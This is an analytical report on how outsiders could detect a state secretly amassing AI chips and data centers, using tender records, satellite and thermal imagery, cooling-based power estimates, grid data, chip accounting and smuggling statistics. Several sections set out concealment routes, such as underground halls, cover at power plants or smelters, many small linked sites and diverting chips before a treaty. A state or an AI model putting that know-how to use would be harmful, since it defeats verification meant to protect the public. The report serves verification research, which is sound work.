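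A request doesn't prove that a purchase took place, and an award doesn't prove delivery. Even when a purchase is complete, the record may not show where the chips came from. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the United States has blacklisted, bought two Nvidia H200s from a local supplier. Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist* notes that the record does not show how the supplier got them. A buyer can also use chips without taking delivery of them by renting computing power. The same university signed five rental contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

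Searching procurement records for chip names would miss the chips at the center of a rebuild, because a state would not use public tenders to buy ungoverned chips from itself. Searching for inputs such as cleanroom equipment, photoresist and cooling plant would make more sense. A fall in requests for governed chips could also be a sign, because military laboratories that requested them for years and then stopped might have found another supply. But McFaul and Bresnick found that many Chinese military tenders already require domestic technology, so a policy of buying Chinese products could explain the fall.

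### When a state stops publishing tenders

A procurement record can be useful even when it omits the buyer's name, because it may still show the supplier, price and product. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found buyers whose names were withheld from official data. A withheld name usually means the buyer is sensitive. A sudden rise in unnamed buyers of chipmaking equipment would be more suspicious than a rise across all products, which could result from a new secrecy rule.

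If the records disappeared altogether, analysts would notice quickly. WireScreen's 500 requests over seven years average about six a month. If they arrived at random, only about one month in 400 would have none. But tenders cluster around budget deadlines and sometimes appear late, so an analyst would probably wait a few months before concluding that publication had stopped.

If China stopped publishing military tenders, it would be hard to work out why. Foreign researchers and newspapers have spent 2026 drawing attention to these tenders, and any government might respond by closing the archive. The closure would therefore be weak evidence of a rebuild. It also wouldn't help detect a program that never used public tenders, and the EUV project got some of its parts through intermediaries and second-hand markets.

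Old records would still have some value because they identify companies that supplied sensitive buyers. An analyst could watch whether those companies suddenly hire more people or move to larger premises. A state that gave up open tenders might also rely on fewer, trusted suppliers. An outsider would then have fewer companies to find, but each company's staff would see more of the program.

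## Finding data centers from images, electricity and heat

A state can acquire chips without a public tender, but it still has to run them somewhere. Heat is the hardest sign of a large data center to hide, because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat.

### Searching a region and recognising a building

A search starts in places that suit a data center, such as land near strong transmission lines, power plants or existing data centers. Buying sharp images of a whole region would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a province of 100,000 square kilometres would cost at least $1.5 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres wide, which show cleared land and large new roofs. An analyst can use these to choose a few sites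 and then buy images of those sites with pixels of 50 centimetres or less.

After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found the sites by scanning images of the county for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centers from images alone, because the buildings can be too generic. If a state were secretly rebuilding, information from a supplier, a defector or an intercepted message would probably have to narrow the search first.

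In close-up images, Epoch AI looks for three features together: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and a substation. A warehouse can have the same flat roof, but it has loading bays and trucks around its edges. Chinese substations are often inside a plain building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. In images taken before the roof went on, the layout of the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

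### From fans to megawatts

The number and size of the cooling units give an estimate of how much computing equipment a building can support. Let *n* be the number of units, *c* the heat that each can remove, and *k* an overhead factor for heat from power supplies and lighting. The IT power is then

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,c}{k}$$

Epoch AI estimates *c* from the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It then estimates the whole site's power draw by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

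A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's method gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW of cooling under standard industry conversions. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total site power, so the building could support roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

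Estimates are rarely this close, because similar-looking cooling units can remove different amounts of heat. Judging by product data, the true capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Mistaking one type of unit for another causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

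The next step is to estimate a site's computing capacity from its electrical power. If Epoch AI doesn't know what hardware a site uses, it looks at which chips the owner had acquired about three months before the building opened. This would not work well for a secret rebuild, because the program's chips would not appear in sales estimates and the analyst would have to guess which ones it used. 100 MW would support about 48,000 H100e at the ratio for Horinger's current chips, 27,000 at the ratio expected for Huawei's Ascend 950, and 118,000 at the ratio for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, where Epoch AI estimates 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW.

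### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye used this method in November 2026 to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, which has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the North zone because one building they examined there had only three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as average data center equipment, and the cooling equipment on those roofs could not have removed the heat. That equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the buildings probably weren't just waiting for more of it to be delivered.

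The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough to support at most 286 MW of IT power. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around the fans gave clues about how much of the equipment was running. The ghosts appear because many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade is in a different place in each color.

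Epoch AI's page on the site gives the sequence for each building.

| Image date | What analysts saw | IT power judged to be in use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | None |
| February 2025 | Building 1 complete; Building 4 still short of several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 | None |
| June 2025 | Moving fans on Building 1 | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane and no vapor above Building 4 | 42 MW |
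| May 2026 | Moving fans on Building 4; cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Moving fans on Building 5 | 170 MW |

Building 2 had shown no sign of operation by August. According to a local government notice, it passed a completion filing in September, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

An analyst could not have told which two of the three zones were for AI until the cooling equipment arrived, because work began on all three at once and their buildings look alike. Building 5 still had no cooling in June 2025 and was running by August 2026, so its cooling gave at most 14 months of warning, compared with 34 months for the cleared land.

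Cottier and Bye estimated each building's chips from what Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. The total of 81,000 H100e given earlier represents about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

### Why the estimate has such a wide range

The 90 percent interval for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, probably owes much of its width to the cooling estimate. Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for a 90 percent interval is

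$$1.4^{\,1.645/1.282} \approx 1.54$$

Uncertainty about power alone would then give a range of about 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. Studying several buildings might not narrow this range much, because if the method overestimates one type of cooling tower, it will do so for every building that uses that type.

The share of racks in use is also uncertain, because the figure of about 76 percent covers the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone that includes other companies' data centers. If Huawei's halls were half full, the estimate would fall to 53,000 H100e, and if they were full, it would rise to 107,000. The chips could also be older than the sales data suggest, and a building with moving fans may not have all its servers yet. Either would make the true figure lower, which may be why the interval extends proportionally further below 81,000 than above it.

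Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch's researchers checked their result against the capacity of the site's substation, 304 MW, and its backup generators, 230 MW. If the substation supplies all four buildings and nothing else, it couldn't run 286 MW of IT equipment and the cooling for it. But with 76 percent of the racks in use, the four buildings would need about 216 MW for IT. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 302 MW, almost exactly the substation's capacity. This agreement may be partly luck, since it depends on which buildings the substation serves and whether 1.4 is the right multiplier for Huawei.

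Using more sources usually improves an estimate of a data center's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building. A state trying to hide a site would leave outsiders with fewer figures to compare.

### Checking company statements at Ajman and Memphis

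The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images can show at two sites that their owners had announced. One was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day showed disturbed earth within a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

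Khazna had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, then changed the completion date for the first phase to December 2026. In both cases it exaggerated its progress. A state hiding a rebuild would instead want to understate its progress, and might describe a finished hall as half-built or empty. The same kind of images could expose that, but only if someone already knew where to look.

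The other site was the first Colossus data center, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It has three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW for one and 150 MW for another, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred about 150 MW for the third because it was roughly the same size as the 150 MW one. The utility later planned to supply another 150 MW, which was consistent with this estimate. Estimates from cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, while the published expectation was 300 MW.

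xAI also used gas turbines in Memphis because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* includes photographs taken from a plane that show 35 turbines, though the company had applied for permits for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists says officials offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the Law Center, which campaigned against the turbines, says there were no permits. In July 2025 xAI received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

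### Heat from machines that are running

Ordinary photographs could not easily show how many of xAI's 35 turbines were running. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reports that local officials said only 15 were in use. The Law Center then paid for a flight with a thermal camera, and DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 were giving off heat.

Journalists later used the method at another xAI site, in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal footage from a drone. According to DroneXL (2026), the footage showed at least 15 turbines running nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had clarified that such turbines need permits. Mississippi regulators considered the turbines portable and therefore exempt, so the footage did not settle whether they were running legally.

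Planes and drones can't fly freely over a country that is hiding a data center, so outsiders would need thermal cameras in orbit. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres of ground across. The company says the image shows which chillers and transformers are active and which are idle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026.

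These images could show that a hall the state described as empty was in use. They are less useful for working out what the computers do. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, but an AI data center with similar cooling could look much the same. Chips would also give off the same heat with or without locks.

### Power lines and grid records

A substation's capacity is an upper limit on what a site can draw from the grid, and the lines leading to it provide another estimate. The power that a three-phase circuit carries is approximately

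$$P = \sqrt{3}\,V I$$

where *V* is the voltage between lines and *I* is the current. A 220-kilovolt circuit carrying 800 amperes delivers about 305 MW. The 500,000 H100e program, whose chips need about 1.05 GW, would draw 1.26 to 1.47 GW once cooling and other overheads are included. That would take five such circuits, plus a spare. A single 500-kilovolt circuit could do the same job, so an analyst has to judge the voltage from the height of the towers and the length of the insulators as well as counting the lines.

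The full program would use about as much electricity as a large aluminum smelter. Aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, so a constant 1 GW could produce about 630,000 tonnes a year. The program one-tenth its size would use about as much as a big electric steelworks. An electric steel furnace needs about 450 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of scrap, so a constant 100 MW could melt almost two million tonnes a year.

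A data center drawing a constant 1 GW uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. National statistics would not reveal it in China, where it would be less than a thousandth of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours used each year. In a country that used 30 terawatt-hours, it would be nearly 30 percent of the total and almost impossible to miss.

An analyst would learn more from the power records of a single substation. A steel furnace's power draw rises and falls as it melts each batch, while a smelter's is almost constant. A data center's draw is also fairly steady, though large training jobs can change it within seconds. Such records are rarely public, but an intelligence agency might steal them.

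A state can also keep much of a site's power out of grid records by generating it nearby. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, whose first two phases will need 240 MW. Its builder, Envision, is adding batteries and 420 MW of wind farms. If the farms averaged 40 percent of their capacity, they would provide 168 MW. The grid would then have to supply only about 72 MW on average, but the wind farms would be easy to see.

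The first 120 MW at Ulanqab took less than a year to build. If a secret program could build that quickly, outsiders would have much less warning than they had at Horinger.

### What the public survey covers

The largest public survey of AI data centers, by Epoch AI, lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Cooling and other equipment bring their total capacity to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of this capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

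Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its average site has an IT power of about 160 MW. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and that together these could hold a significant amount of compute. The database also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. This is a bigger gap when looking for a secret rebuild, because a state might put its chips in older data centers.

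Even the total size of China's data center industry is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity above 24 GW, and notes that published estimates of capacity differ by a factor of 15. The 24 GW includes ordinary data centers. The full program's 1.05 GW would be about 4 percent of that total, so an error of a few percent in the total could hide it.

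### Underground sites and industrial cover

A state could hide a data center underground, but it would still have to bring the heat to the surface, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb a large site's output for long. Air or water would carry the heat out through vents, cooling towers, or pipes to a river or lake.

The table shows how much water different heat loads would involve. The lake figures use

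$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{K A}$$

where *P* is the heat, *A* is the lake's area and *K* is the rate at which its surface loses extra heat, here about 40 watts per square metre for each degree. This is a rough value for cooling ponds, and it increases as the water gets hotter.

| Heat load | Water evaporated per day, if evaporation removes all the heat | River flow that it would warm by 5 °C | Warming of a lake of 1 km² |
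|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.35 million litres | 0.5 m³ per second | 0.25 °C |
| 100 MW | 3.5 million litres | 5 m³ per second | 2.5 °C |
| 1 GW | 35 million litres | 48 m³ per second | About 25 °C |

A small lake can hide the waste heat from a 10 MW data center easily, and from a 100 MW one with some luck. It can't hide the heat from a 1 GW data center, because the water would be warm enough to show up even in coarse thermal images. A large river or the sea could dilute the heat far better, although a warm patch might remain near the outlet.

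An existing industrial site gives good cover because it already has equipment that would look suspicious elsewhere. A closed smelter has transmission lines and a large substation, so an analyst might see nothing new except rows of cooling units. A power plant gives even better cover because it also masks the data center's heat. A plant that produces 1 GW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency releases about 1.5 GW of waste heat, and a 100 MW data center next door would increase that by only 7 percent. The plant would send less electricity to the grid than expected from its fuel use, but outsiders would need reliable figures for both to detect the gap.

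A state could also use a building design with little visible cooling. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch's researchers expect the design to become less practical as new chips produce more heat in less space. A state that put secrecy first could keep using it by spreading its chips across more buildings. At the average density of ordinary data centers, it would need more than 190 Horinger-sized buildings instead of the 19 in the earlier calculation.

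### The military complex in Beijing

Images can't establish the purpose of a site that has an obvious reason for secrecy. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a new military complex in southwest Beijing could hide a large AI campus. It relies on a Financial Times report of a high-security site of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. Webster argues that the site's military role would explain the guards and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

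Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and that his search was preliminary. He also thinks the complex probably serves as a protected command center. Guards and tunnels are about as likely at a command center as at a hidden data center, so they are little evidence of a data center. He makes a misleading comparison when he says the complex is far bigger than Meta's planned Louisiana campus, which he puts at about 92 acres. That equals the four million square feet of floor area Meta announced for its buildings, but the site itself is much larger.

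Power and heat would provide a better test than the size of the site. A command center also needs electricity and cooling, but probably nothing close to 1 GW. New high-voltage lines, large vents or a much warmer lake would therefore be strong evidence that the site had another purpose. Without these signs, a gigawatt campus would be unlikely, but the site could still contain a cluster of 50 or 100 MW, because its power use and heat could look like the ordinary needs of a large base. Only an inspection or an inside source could rule out a cluster of that size.

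### Many small sites linked together

Webster also argues that a covert program would want a single giant campus, because chips in different places lose time waiting for data. If he is right, a state can't train large models without building something conspicuous. But distance adds little delay. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, while one step of a large training run can take many seconds.

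The amount of data matters more. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Sending all of them over a link of one terabit per second takes *C* = 16 seconds. If each training step takes *T* = 20 seconds and the sites exchange parameters every *s* steps, the share of time spent on useful work is

$$E = \frac{sT}{sT + C}$$

Exchanging after every step gives 56 percent, and exchanging after every 50 steps gives 98 percent. These figures don't account for the extra training that models may need to reach the same quality if they synchronise rarely. They also assume that the chips stop during each exchange, although engineers could overlap some of the work.

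Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a Chinese research network linking 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The article is a company blog post, and the efficiency depends heavily on the job. Still, the calculation shows that such a figure is possible if the sites don't exchange data too often. Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to assume that a rebuild would need one giant campus.

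Each small site would be hard to recognise. One of Google's cooling towers in Omaha can remove as much heat as three 10 MW sites produce, so the cooling for one site could look like that of a factory or a large office complex. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings without showing the usual features of a data center.

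Splitting the program into smaller sites doesn't necessarily lower the chance that outsiders find part of it. If they have a 20 percent chance of finding each of ten large sites, and the chances are independent, they have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. With a hundred small sites and a 2 percent chance for each, the figure is 87 percent. But finding one 100 MW site would reveal a tenth of the program and might justify an inspection, while a 10 MW site would reveal only a hundredth and look like an ordinary commercial site. Tracking the chips is therefore more promising than searching for the buildings when a program is spread across many small sites.

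## Comparing the chips made with the chips located

An analyst who can't find a hundred small sites can start from the other end and ask how many chips a country should have. Chip accounting compares that number with the chips whose location and use are known:

$$U = P + I - R - L$$

Here *U* is the number of chips unaccounted for, *P* is the number made in the country, *I* is the number imported (minus re-exports), *R* is the number retired and *L* is the number located.

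Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a real example of a single owner with chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

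### Small errors in large totals

The number of missing chips is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of the large numbers can swamp it. Suppose an analyst has these estimates for a country, in H100e:

| Term | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 3,000,000 | 150,000 (5%) |
| Imported | 2,000,000 | 60,000 (3%) |
| Retired | 300,000 | 60,000 (20%) |
| Located | 4,600,000 | 46,000 (1%) |
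| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | 178,000 |

If the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{150^2 + 60^2 + 60^2 + 46^2} \approx 178 \text{ thousand}$$

The analyst has found a gap of 100,000 H100e, which could be a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. But a gap of that size would often appear by chance in a country that was hiding nothing. By the rule of thumb used earlier for tool imports, a gap would have to be twice the typical error, or about 357,000 H100e, to stand out. For a gap of 100,000 to stand out, the combined error would have to fall to 50,000, which is one percent of all the chips made and imported. Better figures for imports, retirements and locations wouldn't be enough, because the error in production alone is 150,000.

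The number of retired chips is the easiest figure for a state to falsify. If it reported 400,000 dead chips instead of 300,000, the gap would disappear. Inspectors would therefore have to check dead chips as closely as they check rejected dies at a fab.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips. A five percent error in that figure would be another 100,000 H100e.

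### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of the world's AI chips can't be traced. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100 equivalents) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were attributed to China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

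Most of the tracing was easy because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and had no reason to hide it.

The limit of a million assumes that the known owners have their chips and use them as they claim. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified data centers housing only 15 percent of the total. A state could take chips from a company it controls while the company remained their owner on paper, so the largest hidden cluster could in principle exceed a million.

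The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that some chips will remain unaccounted for. It asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales and detect new clusters, but doesn't require a register of every chip, because the paper expects few to be missing once all the clusters are catalogued. The paper also suggests phasing in the rules, starting with data centers above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a state several weeks to break up a cluster of 20,000 H100e before inspectors asked about it.

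### The case for tracking chips

Despite these problems, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers, mainly because the data centers can be small. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such clusters hold 100,000 chips. Even if training across twenty sites cost 30 percent more than training at one, a state could afford it. Chips' computing power per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years a cluster as powerful as 5,000 H100s would need only about 1.5 MW.

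Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabs, so verifiers could register each chip as it left the fab and then use cameras or a device on the chip to confirm that it stayed where it was supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction.

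The argument depends on a secure supply chain, so it is much weaker for a state that makes its own chips. When Nvidia sells chips made by TSMC, two companies outside the buyer's control know how many there are. The number of chips made is the most important number in the subtraction, and a suspected state with its own fab would be the one supplying it.

Outsiders can estimate a fab's AI chip output from its capacity only if they know what else it makes. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's AI chips to take at most 20,000 of SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month, so an analyst who knew the capacity exactly could still be wrong about AI chip production by a factor of three. An extra 1,000 wafers a month would be less than two percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. At the yield and die size used earlier, those wafers would make about 146,000 H100e a year, which is more than the gap in the example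 above.

Import records can narrow the range for now, because Chinese AI chips still rely partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines customs records with production data to estimate which countries have the chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's disadvantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A count based on imports will then miss more of the total.

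### How many smuggled chips outsiders miss

Smuggling is the best available test of how well outsiders can count hidden chips. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI found public allegations that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had gone missing or been diverted toward China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the amount that actually reached China is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The alleged amount is about 45 percent of the median.

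Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the documented compute. One is Megaspeed, with about 111,000 H100e. The other is an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro to send $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. If neither case had become public, the public record would contain about 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total and blended them. The first starts from the diversion cases, discounts them because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales up to account for undiscovered cases. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and reporters have counted dozens of vendors. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a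 year. It then added a share for buyers who avoid the market. This gives 700,000 H100e.

The 45 percent is not a measured detection rate. For the first estimate, Epoch AI had to assume what share of diversion is detected, and it used a median of 25 percent with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The documented share looks higher than 25 percent because it counts allegations at face value. Across Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, the documented cases could be anywhere from a fifth of the true total to all of it.

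Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI modeled its market estimate on the think tank's method. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

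Chips bought for a covert rebuild would probably be harder to count than chips sold by vendors, because vendors have to advertise and reporters can call them. A state that bought chips for itself through a front company would not need to advertise, so only the evidence of diversion would remain.

### How late the evidence arrives

Some of the smuggling cases can be dated well enough to show how long the public waited.

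| Case | When the chips moved | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of over $1 billion during the H20 ban | April to July 2025 | July 2025 | Up to 3 months |
| $510 million of Supermicro servers | April and May 2025 | By April 2026 | Up to a year |
| Chinese university purchases | July 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 to 14 months |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months to over 3 years |

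The first two rows come from Epoch AI and the last two from C4ADS. Governments can know sooner; according to Epoch AI, US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment.

These delays are too short to be typical, because the table can include only cases that somebody has found. Smuggling from 2025 that is discovered in 2028 will have a delay of three years, but it can't appear in the table yet. The count for any recent year is therefore likely to rise, so a low figure for the latest year isn't a sign that smuggling has stopped. A delay of even one year would use up more than half of the 21 months in the earlier example of a switched fab.

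### Two estimates of China's compute

In 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the AI compute available to China. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply of chips, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from what the chips would be used for. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk divides the supply into four parts:

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
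|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which is too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. The total also includes chips that have burnt out. The relevant figure for a rebuild is the 1.8 million H100e inside China, because a foreign host could cut off the rented chips.

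On the demand side, ChinaTalk estimates that running finished models for chatbots, businesses, video and surveillance keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time, so ChinaTalk divides by 0.55 to get 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brings this to about 558,000 after rounding. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China owns are working at any moment, so it divides by 0.2 to get a total of 2.8 million.

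The 20 percent figure comes from conversations and common estimates, and the total depends heavily on it. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should be applied to the number working, which is the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that sum by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. The close agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

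A comment quoted on ChinaTalk suggests that the demand article's estimate may instead be too low. It cites an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day. At the article's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e, about thirty times its estimate. Small models, which need less computing power per token, may handle many of those tokens, but outsiders don't know what share.

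A supply estimate well above the demand estimate could in principle point to a secret program, but the comparison would not reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e. The two ranges are millions of H100e wide, and the demand article's least certain figure is its estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses combined.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that a single total leaves out differences in what chips do well. The H20 counts for little in H100 equivalents (H100e) but has fast memory, so it is good at running finished models. Training needs the best chips, which are a small part of the stock.

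### China's official figure

China also publishes a total for its AI computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* reports that the industry ministry put it at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. The headline compares this with China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which would have a combined 0.3 exaflops.

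Much of the difference comes from the units. The Top500 measures high-precision arithmetic for scientific work. The ministry counts simpler operations used in AI, and a chip can do many more of these per second. The Star gives the official figure as 120 to 230 exaflops when converted to the Top500's standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700.

The rest of the difference comes from what the list covers. It ranks machines whose owners choose to submit them, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced ones, according to the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra. The list also doesn't try to count every AI data center. A gap between the list and a national total is therefore weak evidence of hidden computing power, especially when the ministry announced that total itself.

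The official figure of 1,882 exaflops is more useful when converted to H100e. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, the format commonly used for training. If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, the total is about 1.9 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counted 8-bit operations, the total is about 0.9 million.

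The official total is still too rough for counting chips. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The difference of 292 exaflops between the two official figures would be about 300,000 H100e if measured at 16-bit precision, and could come from new chips, a different definition or both. A state with a secret program could also leave that program's chips out of the total.

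### Chips diverted before a deal

A state that expects an agreement could hide chips before anyone begins counting them. In a supplement to *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent interval assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal and that the United States also carries out its side competently.

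The percentages are shares of the compute that exists when the deal starts. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The median estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100e, or about 0.75 percent of that total. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

Under the deal, verifiers would then look for existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of these are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and verifiers would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would fail to locate 1.5 percent of the chips, which is just above the AI Futures range and equal to 3 million H100e. The scenario's covert project has 500,000 H100e, or only 0.25 percent.

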